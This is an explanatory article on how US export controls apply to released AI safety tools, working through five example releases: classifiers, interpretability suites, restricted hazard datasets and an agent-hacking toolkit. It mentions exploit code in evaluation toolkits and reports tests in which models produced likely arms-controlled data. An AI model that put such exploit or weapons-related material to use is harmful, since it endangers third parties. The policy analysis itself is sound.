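# Export controls and publicly released AI safety tools

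## Safety tools released in public and the basics of US export control

Export controls are government rules on sending goods, software and technical knowledge abroad, or on sharing them with foreign nationals at home. The US rules that matter most to AI developers are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Developers publish a growing number of tools meant to make AI systems safer, and anyone can download them, including laboratories in rival states.

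A file open to everyone normally falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so its developer needs no licence under them, whoever downloads it. The EAR may well cover a file that the developer keeps private or gives only to approved applicants. US rules can also cover the help a developer gives to a particular user, even when the file itself is open to everyone.

### Five example releases

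A "safety artifact" is any released file meant to make AI safer. Five releases, labelled A to E, cover the main kinds.

Release A consists of the open weights of a safety classifier, a model that judges whether a message or an image breaks a content policy. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the code that runs them they make up the working model. OpenAI put two such classifiers on the download site Hugging Face, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and deploy them (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). An older kind of classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's models take the policy as an input alongside the content and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it, so a user can change the policy without retraining the model. That user could presumably be a censor. The French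 company Mistral released a smaller counterpart in August 2026. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training) that handles text and images and runs on a single graphics card. The user asks a yes-or-no question about the content, and the safety score reflects how strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

Release B is a suite of interpretability tools for an open-weight model, whose weights the public can download. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features match something a person can recognise, such as text about online scams. *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) provides autoencoders for every size of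 Google's open Gemma 3 models. The files are themselves weights, and training the suite involved more than a trillion parameters in total. The suite's download page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model lists autoencoders for every layer, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features, and transcoders, which reproduce the output of one of the model's components in the same sparse form.

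China has a counterpart to Release B. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team published autoencoders for seven of its models and showed that they can be used to steer and train models as well as inspect them. If *h* is the model's internal state at some layer and *d* is the direction of a feature, then replacing *h* with *h* + α*d* strengthens the matching behaviour when α is positive and suppresses it when α is negative. The team used this method to stop a model from slipping into Chinese while answering in English, and it used the features in training to reduce such faults. A tool for understanding a model can therefore also help to build a better one, which is one reason a government might want to control it.

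Release C is the same kind of suite for a closed-weight model, whose developer does not release the weights. No major developer appears to have published one in full. The closest example is OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which describes an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. OpenAI opened a public viewer for the features but released autoencoders only for GPT-2 small, an old open model. Anthropic made a similar choice in May 2026. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains how the company turned the activations of its Claude models into readable text, but the release consists of training code and trained tools for several open models. An earlier Anthropic library, for tracing the internal steps behind an answer, also works on open-weight models.

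A full Release C is especially sensitive for the 2026 method because Anthropic would have to publish two altered copies of Claude. The method trains one copy of the model under study to turn an activation into a written explanation, and another to rebuild the activation from that explanation. A sparse autoencoder contains no copy of the model, but outsiders could do little with it without access to the model's activations.

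Release D is a dataset of hazardous questions that must be requested through a form. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio made with the Center for AI Safety, has 322 questions in text and images about practical laboratory work. SecureBio gives it free to organisations with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety, "subject to export restrictions". Caution is reasonable because skill at fixing failed experiments is useful to attackers as well as honest researchers. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 43.8%.

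The same two organisations split another resource between open and restricted release. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* is an open set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, meant as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A related collection of biology papers, for testing methods that make a model forget such knowledge, is available only through an application form. Applicants agree in CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora* not to share the papers beyond their listed collaborators without permission.

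Release E is an evaluation toolkit that contains exploit code (programs that break into vulnerable software). In this example, the repository holds hacking tasks for AI agents, the deliberately weak servers they attack, a working exploit for each task to prove it can be solved, and scripts that score the attempts. An attacker could use some of these files without changes, but could hardly do the same with an autoencoder.

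### How the EAR work

An item is "subject to the EAR" if the regulations cover it at all. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and some foreign-made items that contain US content or are based on US technology. It then excludes several classes of item. The important one here is published software and technology, roughly whatever the developer has made available to the public without restricting its further circulation. Items that are not subject to the EAR carry no obligations under it, and BIS warns exporters not to confuse them with items that are subject to the EAR but need no licence.

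A safety tool that a company doesn't release is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Software from fundamental research is not subject to the EAR as long as the researchers intend to publish it, but it becomes subject to them once the researchers or their company decide to keep it proprietary. OpenAI's unreleased autoencoder for GPT-4 is probably subject to the EAR for this reason.

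If an item is subject to the export regulations, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad category, and the letter after it gives the kind of item, such as D for software or E for technology, which here means technical information. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, gives the example of 0A979, which covers police helmets and shields. Each entry also lists the reasons for control and the available licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for transactions that meet set conditions.

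Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99. Most commercial products are EAR99, and BIS says they generally need no licence unless they are going to an embargoed country, to a party of concern or into a prohibited use. An unreleased safety classifier would probably be EAR99. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, found that existing controls on AI software were narrow and aimed only at niche, closed-weight AI. One of them was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced.

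Items classified as EAR99 are still subject to US export regulations, so a safety team takes a risk if it treats them as uncontrolled. gpt-oss-safeguard, as published, is outside the regulations and so is not EAR99. If OpenAI had kept the same weights private and emailed them to a research group in an embargoed country, it could have needed a licence.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The exporter compares the reason for control in the item's ECCN entry with the destination. The end-user and end-use rules can require a licence even when the list does not, including for EAR99 items. The recipient's other conduct may also put a transaction off limits, and BIS gives as examples contracting, financing and freight forwarding in support of a weapons-proliferation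 project. If a licence is needed, the exporter applies to BIS for one covering that transaction.

The government can also act against a single company. BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which is a notice that a specific transaction now needs a licence. In June 2026, the government issued an order against two Anthropic models.

Under the EAR, sending an item out of the United States by any means is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco shows unreleased interpretability code to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to China. Whether it needs a licence depends on the code's classification,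 and EAR99 code usually does not need one.

Object code, meaning compiled software, is exempt from the deemed-export rule. Model weights are harder to classify because BIS's definition of a deemed export does not mention them. The diffusion rule classified certain weights as technology, under ECCN 4E091. Storing unclassified software on servers abroad, or sending it to them, is not an export if the company protects it with end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo.

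Foreign-made software can also fall under the EAR, typically when controlled US software makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for the most heavily sanctioned destinations. These rules don't apply to Shieldstral or Qwen-Scope as long as they count as publicly available, because publicly available foreign software is also outside the EAR, according to the eCFR's *Steps regarding scope of the EAR*, the official sequence of checks for exporters.

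### Commerce, State and Treasury

The EAR are one of three main systems. Cremean sets out the division of labour, which the table condenses.

| | Commerce | State | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Bureau of Industry and Security | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls | Office of Foreign Assets Control |
| Field | Civilian items with military uses | Weapons and other defence articles | Economic and trade sanctions |
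| Main statute | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) | Arms Export Control Act | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| Rules | EAR | International Traffic in Arms Regulations | Sanctions regulations |
| List | Commerce Control List | US Munitions List | Specially Designated Nationals List, among others |

The State Department's rules depend on what the item is, while Treasury's depend mainly on who the other party is, so a harmless item can still cause legal trouble if the recipient is on a sanctions list. Commerce's rules, the EAR, depend on both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy each regulate a narrower range of nuclear exports. A developer whose tool falls outside the EAR is still subject to the other agencies' rules.

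### The order of questions for a releaser

The official sequence in the eCFR is to check first whether another agency has exclusive control of the item, and then whether the item is publicly available. Starting with publication is more practical for a safety team because it settles most cases. The team can then check whether an exception keeps the published file subject to the EAR, whether another regime applies, and whether the team is supplying anything besides the file.

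On the first question, Releases A and B fairly clearly count as published, since anyone can download the files. The Linux Foundation, in *The EAR and Open Source Software* (2020), takes the same view of open source software in general, including compiled binaries. For Release C, the answer differs by file. OpenAI's paper, code and feature viewer are public, but the GPT-4 autoencoder behind the viewer is not, and showing its output does not publish the autoencoder itself.

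Release D probably does not count as published, because SecureBio chooses who receives the virology questions and the form for the biology papers forbids passing them on. Sharing the material may still not require a licence. Information that does not meet the EAR's definition of "technology" is outside the regulations even if it is unpublished, and some exam questions may be too general to meet that definition. For questions that do meet it, whether a licence is needed depends on their classification and the recipient.

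The exceptions for published files concern certain encryption software and files for making firearms. An ordinary classifier or autoencoder contains neither, but the author of a toolkit like Release E should check for encryption code. Releases D and E also need the closest check against the arms rules because of their subject matter. Sanctions can matter for any of the five releases once the developer deals with a particular person or organisation.

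The last question is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a company publishes a classifier, and a foreign ministry then asks for help fitting it to the ministry's systems. The company's engineers send an unreleased, improved version and private notes on how they trained it. The published file is still outside the EAR, but the improved version and the notes are new, unpublished items, so the company has to determine separately whether the EAR covers each of them.

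Export controls can apply to help even when no new item is transferred. Under the official steps, every US person who exports published software must also check General Prohibition Seven, which restricts US persons' support for weapons proliferation. The Linux Foundation describes such restrictions as narrow, covering certain weapons of mass destruction, and military intelligence in some countries. It also says that business meetings, event planning and marketing fall outside the EAR. If the company posts a bug fix for everyone, that is another publication, but writing the same fix at the request of a foreign missile programme could count as support for that programme.

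## Deciding whether a release counts as published

Two provisions of the EAR settle most cases. Section 734.3(b)(3) lists the information and software that fall outside the regulations, starting with published material, and section 734.7(a) defines "published". The current definition comes from BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a rule that took effect that September, accompanied by BIS questions and answers under the same title. The definition does not mention model weights, and most of the official examples concern theses, journals and conferences, so a safety team has to work out how they apply to weights.

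The team also has to decide for itself whether its toolkit is subject to the EAR. BIS will tell an exporter which ECCN fits an item, and it issues advisory opinions, but under section 734.3(d) nobody may rely on either as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR. BIS could therefore assign an ECCN to a toolkit that the regulations don't cover.

The rest of the list in section 734.3(b)(3) covers the results of fundamental research, university teaching, patents, non-proprietary descriptions of systems and certain telemetry data. According to BIS, the teaching exclusion allows a lecturer to discuss unpublished laboratory results in a catalogue course with students of any nationality. The exclusion does not cover a company's own training course, though the course might qualify as an open seminar if any interested and technically qualified person could attend for a reasonable fee.

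### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

"Unclassified" means that the government has not made the information secret under the executive order on national security information, and it has nothing to do with ECCNs. Software can therefore fall under a strict entry on the Commerce Control List and still become published when its owner posts it. One commenter on the 2015 draft rule called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the definition sets no minimum time online, and another warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the definition and confirmed that material published in this way is not subject to the EAR.

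Whether a release is "available to the public" depends on who can get the file, not on how many people do. BIS counts university libraries as open to the public, even if they control entry to prevent theft or keep users safe. A doctoral thesis that is not readily available in the library is unpublished, even if the university holds a copy elsewhere. An older version of BIS's answer, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), gave the example of a thesis in open stacks and listed in the catalogue. The online equivalent is presumably a page that a stranger can find and open. An unlisted link that a researcher sends to six colleagues looks more like a thesis kept outside the library.

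The words about "further dissemination" mean that people who have the file must be free to pass it on. BIS has clarified that copyright does not count as a restriction on doing so.

The definition then gives five examples of how material can be published: subscriptions open to anyone who wants to obtain or buy the material, public libraries and collections, unlimited distribution at open conferences, public dissemination in any form (including posting on a public website), and submission for publication. Since a subscription can cost money, charging for a file does not stop it from counting as published.

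BIS treats a conference as open if all technically qualified members of the public are eligible to attend and attendees may take notes. Organisers may charge a fee that reflects their costs and select applicants by scientific or technical competence, so an invitation-only conference can qualify. Presenting results at a closed AI safety workshop that bans all note-taking would not count as publishing them.

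The submission route has the most useful wording for AI researchers. It covers a manuscript, a "computer-readable dataset", a formula, algorithms "or some other representation of knowledge", as long as the sender intends to make the material public if it is accepted. The material can be sent to co-authors, editors and reviewers in any country, researchers conducting fundamental research, or the organisers of open conferences. An evaluation dataset clearly fits. Model weights are not listed, but they could reasonably count as "some other representation of knowledge".

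Two narrow groups of files, certain encryption software and ready-to-use files for making firearms, remain subject to the EAR even after publication.

### Whether weights are software or technology

The EAR define software as programs, meaning instructions that a computer can carry out, and technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain or repair an item. Model weights don't clearly fit either definition. They are numbers and contain no instructions, but the program that uses them can't produce meaningful output without them.

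BIS has not classified model weights consistently. In the AI diffusion rule, BIS (2025) described AI models as "software programs" and weights as numerical parameters inside them. Yet it controlled the weights of the largest closed models as technology, under an entry it removed in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

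It makes no difference whether a published file is labeled software or technology, because the definition of "published" covers both. The exclusion for fundamental research also covers both, though BIS first proposed to mention only technology. Thirty-two commenters objected, some arguing that researchers may write up their findings in computer language as well as in English, and BIS added software to the final text.

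Whether a file is classed as technology or object code can matter while it is still private, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and exempts object code. A careful company will treat its private weights as technology.

A developer could also argue that a private file is neither software nor technology, and so falls outside the EAR under a note to section 734.3(b)(3). This argument would be risky for weights, since BIS was ready in 2025 to control some of them as technology, but it is more promising for a set of general-knowledge questions.

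### Licences, gates and blocks

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims too hastily that every open-weight model, including Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, meets the definition automatically. Developers attach very different conditions to weights that people loosely call open. BIS's language in 2025 gives the essay's claim some support. BIS divided models into open-weight and closed-weight, and described closed weights as "not published", with no middle group for models under restrictive licences. But it was not discussing licence terms, and it never enforced the rule.

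A click-through licence by itself has little effect on whether a release counts as published, because anyone who accepts it gets the file, much as anyone who pays gets a subscription. The answer depends on the terms the user accepts.

Many AI licences forbid certain uses, as Meta's Llama licence does through its acceptable-use policy. A file under such a licence is probably still published, because the definition concerns whether people can pass the file on, not how they may use it. Some licences also require anyone who shares the file to attach the same terms. Several common open-source licences do too, and the Linux Foundation counts publicly released open source software as published without making an exception for them. An instruction to obey export laws is also unlikely to matter. Under the rules on fundamental research, a general reference to export control laws is not a specific national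 security control, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a licence.

A ban on redistribution is much harder to judge. On a plain reading, it restricts further dissemination, so the weights are unpublished. A developer could answer that a novel is clearly published even though copyright prevents people from copying it. If the licence only forbids what copyright law would forbid anyway, the weights seem to count as published too.

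The comparison with a textbook is not very convincing. Copyright protects only a textbook's wording, so readers can explain its contents to anyone. Someone who downloads a set of weights has little to pass on except the file itself, so a ban on copying works much like a confidentiality agreement. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, and if it doesn't, the ban rests on contract alone. A developer who wants to be sure of falling outside the EAR should allow redistribution.

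When a site approves each user, whether its files count as published depends on how it grants approval. If the site collects a name and an email address and then lets everyone in, the file is still open to any individual who wants it. If staff read the requests and turn some down, it isn't. This screening differs from the way BIS lets conference organisers choose their audience by competence. A conference may have to limit attendance, and everyone who is technically qualified must still be eligible, whereas safety teams tend to screen for trustworthiness more than for skill.

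Release to a vetted group of researchers fails for the same reason, unless it is a step towards publication. The submission route allows a developer to send material to people conducting fundamental research only if the developer intends to make it public. BIS discusses a company that wants to share proprietary information with a university group that includes a Chinese researcher. If the university is free to publish the information, the EAR do not apply. If the parties have agreed not to publish it, the company must find out whether it needs a licence. Outside testers who receive the weights of a closed model will usually have signed a confidentiality agreement, so those weights remain subject to the EAR.

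A developer who blocks downloads from particular countries out of caution about export rules may weaken the argument that the rules don't apply. The route for public dissemination requires "unlimited distribution", and a site that blocks visitors from China limits distribution. However, a library in Ohio is open to the public even though most of the world cannot visit it. If the licence lets people in other countries share the file, someone will soon post an unblocked copy, and the file probably still counts as published. That conclusion may not hold if the licence forbids users to send the file to the blocked countries, because such a term directly restricts further dissemination.

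With a hosted tool, only the output reaches the public. If a company lets anyone send messages to a safety classifier and returns a score for each, the weights on its servers are still unpublished. Whether offering that access is an export is a separate question.

It is unclear whether leaked weights count as published. A commenter on the 2015 draft definition pointed out that it does not address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said that other laws and regulations address such cases. A company whose private classifier appears on a file-sharing site should therefore not assume that the leak lets it export its own copies freely.

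### Before the file goes public

The EAR do not require permission to post a file. BIS says they do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". A scientist can send a paper on a tightly controlled subject to a foreign journal without a licence, because the planned publication will make the results public. By the same reasoning, a developer can upload weights to a foreign website to release them there. In 2015, the State Department proposed changing its arms rules to require official approval before some technical data could enter the public domain. BIS received thirty comments against that proposal and replied that its own definition of "published" had no corresponding provision.

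The developer's own decision to post is therefore usually the last check, and it is hard to reverse. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they are released.

**Drafts.** A team can send a draft to foreign co-authors and reviewers without involving the EAR if it intends to publish the material it sends. Suppose a company plans to publish an interpretability paper but keep the autoencoder behind it private. It can send the paper to a reviewer in Beijing without involving the EAR. If it also sends the autoencoder so that the reviewer can check the results, that transfer is subject to the EAR, although it may not need a licence.

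**Fundamental research.** Section 734.8 protects work at an earlier stage, before there is anything to submit (full text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, 2024). Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. The researchers must not have agreed to limits on it for commercial secrecy or national security. The resulting technology and software are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. BIS presumes that research at an accredited US university qualifies, but companies can also use the exclusion.

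Company research often fails this test because of internal review. A review does not disqualify the research if it only protects patents and causes no more than a temporary delay, or if it only removes proprietary information that a sponsor supplied. If the company can use the review to keep the results as a trade secret, the results are subject to the EAR. BIS gives the example of a laser researcher in a corporate laboratory who wants to compare results with a visiting colleague from Vietnam. The researcher may need a licence while the company can still withhold the work. Once the company has cleared all of it for publication and the researcher intends to publish, the conversation falls outside the EAR, even before anything is published.

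AI companies presumably check much of their safety research for commercial secrets. For them, the date a paper is cleared can matter more than the date it comes out.

Researchers may also withhold part of their results because of security concerns. BIS says that only the withheld part becomes subject to the EAR. Earlier exports of it do not become violations, but later ones may need a licence. If the researchers drop the restriction, the material qualifies as fundamental research again. A team that publishes an evaluation but withholds its most dangerous questions should treat the two parts separately.

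The exclusion covers the results of research, but not controlled material used to produce them. If a company shares a closed model's weights with outside researchers, those weights stay subject to the EAR even if the researchers publish all their findings.

**Foreign staff.** Companies in the United States often employ foreign engineers whose accounts can open unreleased files. According to BIS, a release happens only when the person actually sees the technology or source code, so an engineer who could open a folder of private autoencoders but never does has not received a release. Anyone who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself. A foreign researcher on a fundamental research project needs no licence as long as the team also intends to publish whatever it gives them to work with.

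### Classifying the five releases

**Release A, the open classifier, is published.** OpenAI's weights are not a government secret. They are software or technology, and it doesn't matter which. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets recipients pass them on. The classifier remains published even if a censor adopts it or someone in an embargoed country downloads it. A new version that OpenAI gave only to approved applicants would not be published.

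**Release B, the interpretability suite for an open-weight model, is also published.** Google lets anyone download the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders. A team in the same position should check the tools' licence as well as the model's, since the two can differ. If the tools' licence bans redistribution, it is unclear whether they count as published. Any extra autoencoders the developer had trained but kept private would be unpublished, even if the rest of the suite was public.

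**Release C, the suite for a closed model, is unpublished if the developer keeps the tools private.** If OpenAI posted its GPT-4 autoencoder openly, that file would count as published, but GPT-4 itself would stay unpublished. It would be harder for Anthropic to publish its tool while keeping Claude unpublished, because its 2026 method for turning activations into text relies on altered copies of Claude, with weights presumably close to the original.

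**Release D, the restricted dataset, is unpublished** because SecureBio chooses who receives the virology questions. The fundamental research exclusion is unlikely to exempt it, since BIS lists results that an investigator withholds because of security concerns among its examples of material subject to the EAR. The dataset would count as published if SecureBio made it available to everyone.

Until then, SecureBio has to consider whether each question contains technology. BIS says that information on an item's basic function or purpose is not technology. A question about what an instrument is for would therefore fall outside the EAR, while a detailed question about how to repair a failed production process might not. Even if a question does contain technology, a list entry that controls "use" technology without naming particular activities applies only to information covering all six of operation,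 installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A single troubleshooting question is unlikely to cover all six, though it could still be EAR99.

People who want the restricted collection of biology papers must apply for it and promise not to share them. Any paper in it that has already appeared in a journal is still published. Only the selection, and anything the organisers added to it, would remain unpublished. The open WMDP questions are published in the ordinary way.

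**Release E, the hacking toolkit, is published if the whole repository is public.** The definition doesn't depend on how dangerous the code is, so a working exploit has the same status as a scoring script. The answer would be different for any encryption code that falls under the exception, and for tasks the developer keeps private so models cannot train on them. Sending those private tasks to a foreign partner would need a separate check.

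Some benchmark developers put the solutions in a password-protected archive to keep them out of training data. If the password is on the same public page, the solutions are available to the public because anyone can open the archive. If the developer gives the password only to people it trusts, the solutions are unpublished, even though anyone can download the archive.

### What to record

Years after sending a copy of a file abroad, a developer may have to show that the file was already public at the time. The developer should record the date and time of posting, the web address and the exact licence in force that day. It also needs proof of open access, such as a test download by someone with no special permissions. If the developer reviewed the work before release, the record should include the date of clearance and a list of anything withheld.

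The record should identify the exact version of each file. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, does this well. Versions matter because modifying an item's design creates a new item for export purposes. BIS illustrates this with a civil aircraft switch that a company adapts for a military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its old classification, and only the technology for the change takes the stricter one. By analogy, if a company publishes a classifier and then fine-tunes it privately, the original weights stay outside the EAR, but the company has to assess the changes separately.

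If the developer later adds an approval form or a stricter licence, it should also record the date of the change, because files it first releases under the new terms may not count as published.

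## Checking the US rules that still apply to published files

A team that plans to publish a file should still check six sets of US rules.

| Check | Trigger | What it demands | Releases it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Software under ECCN 5D002 | Public source code, and a notice if the cryptography is non-standard | E |
| Exploit code | Unpublished hacking tools or know-how | A licence or licence exception; nothing once the material is published | E |
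| Arms data | Technical data on items on the US Munitions List | Government approval before posting | D and E |
| Nuclear data | Nuclear weapons information or unpublished nuclear technology | Secrecy for the first, possibly an authorisation for the second | D, and any nuclear classifier |
| Help and services | Support for weapons programmes or military intelligence | A BIS licence | Any |
| Sanctions | Dealings with a sanctioned party or country | A Treasury licence, unless an exemption applies | Any |

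### Encryption

Encryption software under ECCN 5D002 stays subject to the EAR even after its owner posts it, unless it meets the conditions in eCFR's *Published* and section 742.15(b). Source code qualifies if it is publicly available and the developer has sent any required notice, and the program compiled from it then qualifies too. A compiled program does not qualify if the developer keeps its source code private.

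BIS's *Encryption items* gives the government's reason for the special treatment. The government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for any ideas the code might convey. Litigants have contested this distinction in court.

Before 2021, anyone who published encryption source code had to email the government. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) limited that duty to "non-standard cryptography", a change BIS expected to cut notices by 80%. The term generally means proprietary or unpublished cryptography, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's alert. It includes algorithms that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. A toolkit that uses only standard web encryption needs no notice.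 BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* can easily mislead developers because it still describes the email as a general condition for public source code, but the regulation prevails over this guidance.

If a notice is due, the developer emails BIS and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator either the code's web address or a copy of the code. A developer who sent the address has to write again only if it changes, but one who sent a copy must send a new one each time the cryptographic functions change.

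Release E is the most likely of the five to need a notice. Hacking exercises for AI agents often include puzzles built around a home-made cipher, which looks like non-standard cryptography. Such a cipher may well be too weak to fall under 5D002, but emailing a notice takes less work than determining whether it does.

BIS treats a private product that uses a public encryption library as a new item. The product does not count as public, and the company has to classify it as a whole. Mass-market programs, such as phone apps, follow a separate route. The developer first classifies the app, and it is outside the EAR once anyone can download it for free.

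### Exploit code

The Commerce Control List has had entries for hacking tools since 2022. They derive from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of items to control. The group added "intrusion software" to its list in 2013. BIS proposed matching US rules in 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many warning that the rules would obstruct legitimate security research. The United States then negotiated narrower wording with the group. BIS added that wording to the EAR with *Information Security Controls* (2021), and the changes took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*.

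The main software entry, 4D004, covers programs specially designed to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software. A separate entry, 4E001.c, covers technology for developing intrusion software. BIS confirms in *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that neither applies to published material. If all of Release E is public, its author doesn't need to consider either entry.

The entries matter for any tasks the author keeps private. BIS says that exploits themselves are not within 4D004 and are EAR99, even when unpublished, so the exploit that proves a private task can be solved is probably EAR99. A script that produces new exploits or delivers them to a target could fall under 4D004, and unpublished notes on how to write exploits could fall under 4E001.c. That entry does not cover the notes if the author shares them for vulnerability disclosure (telling those responsible for a flaw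 so that they can fix it) or to respond to a cyber incident.

For material that does fall under these entries, the author can often use a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. Whether it applies depends largely on the recipient:

- The UK's AI Security Institute could receive a private delivery script without a licence. It is a government body, but the UK is not in the country groups for which the exception excludes governments.
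- A private laboratory in China would normally need its American partner to get a licence, unless the exchange counted as vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
- A recipient in Iran could not benefit from the exception at all.
- A Chinese engineer at a company in San Francisco could see the script, provided the engineer was not acting for a government.

The exception also does not apply if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. Tests on the toolkit's own deliberately weak servers do not trigger this restriction.

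If a hacking tool contains encryption functions that fall under the encryption entries, those entries take priority over 4D004. Suppose Release E includes a compiled attack program that encrypts its messages, but omits the source code so that AI agents can't read the solution. The program might remain subject to the EAR even though anyone can download it. Posting the source code as well would normally solve the problem.

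### Arms data

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover items on the US Munitions List and technical data about them. The ITAR take precedence over the EAR and exclude only information in the "public domain", so a developer cannot rely on the EAR's definition of "published" for these items and data.

Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the public domain test, under which information can qualify through bookshops, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, fundamental research, or public release in any form "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency". The list does not include simply posting a file on a website. The research route covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a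 company laboratory cannot use it for its own work. Open conferences held outside the United States do not count either.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* also concludes that information can meet the EAR's test and still fail the ITAR's.

It is less clear whether every route requires approval. The wording mentions approval only for public release in general, not for sale in a bookshop or deposit in a library. The State Department read the rules more strictly in *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), its proposal to revise the definition. It wrote that anyone publishing technical data in a book or journal or on a website must first get authorisation, and that this requirement was "not new". The current definition keeps the older list, not the proposed text. Still, a developer who relies on the wording and posts without authorisation would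 be taking a serious risk, since the department also maintained that technical data posted this way remains under the ITAR.

The department proposed to be more lenient towards people who share technical data that someone else posted online without authorisation. They would commit a violation only if they knew the posting was unauthorised. The government could also give a person notice, after which further sharing would be a violation.

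Release E could trigger this check because BIS warns that military offensive exploits may be defence articles. Release D could trigger it if one of its questions contained technical data about a biological agent on the Munitions List.

A dataset of model answers is a less obvious case. According to Just Security, the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers with help from an expert in classifying arms data. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and they kept the categories secret to avoid guiding others.

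A safety team that runs similar tests and posts the full transcripts could therefore end up publishing arms data that a model wrote. Public access to the model does not solve this, because an answer given to one user has not been published to everyone. The team could publish its method and scores and hold back the answers. To publish the answers too, it can first ask the State Department to decide whether the ITAR covers them.

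### Nuclear data

The Energy Department's Part 810 rules cover assistance to foreign nuclear energy programmes, including transfers of technology. Stony Brook University's list of exemptions includes publicly available information and technology, and the results of fundamental research. Technology counts as publicly available if it is already published or has been prepared for publication. An open dataset of questions from published reactor textbooks should therefore be exempt from Part 810.

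Restricted Data is much harder to deal with. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the term covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the information. It is classified from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it, and posting it online does not declassify it. The government has long maintained that this applies even to information a private person works out independently.

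A safety classifier for nuclear risks may depend on knowledge of this kind. In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency supplied indicators of risk, and Anthropic used them to build the classifier. A company can run such a classifier on its own servers without disclosing the indicators to the public, but if it published the weights, outsiders could test millions of messages and work out what the classifier looks for.

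Releasing a classifier built with government nuclear expertise would not necessarily reveal Restricted Data. The classifier might have learned only that questions about certain subjects are suspicious, without learning the answers. But a developer can't confirm this by inspecting the weights. Anyone who wants to release such a classifier should ask the agency to review the weights, the training examples and the written policy separately. Permission for a company's staff to see the indicators does not allow the company to publish them.

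### Questions about hazardous knowledge

A developer can reduce these risks by changing what goes into a dataset. To avoid releasing sensitive or export-controlled information in the open WMDP dataset, the Center for AI Safety and its partners wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and filtered out sensitive material before publication. For example, a question might test the general biology an attacker would need to understand first, but leave out the steps of the attack.

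With this method, the open score gives safety researchers only indirect evidence of risk, because a model that answers the neighbouring questions correctly may still lack the practical skill that would make it dangerous. SecureBio made the opposite choice with its restricted virology test. A team can combine the two approaches by publishing a screened set and keeping a more realistic one private.

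### Helping weapons programmes and military intelligence

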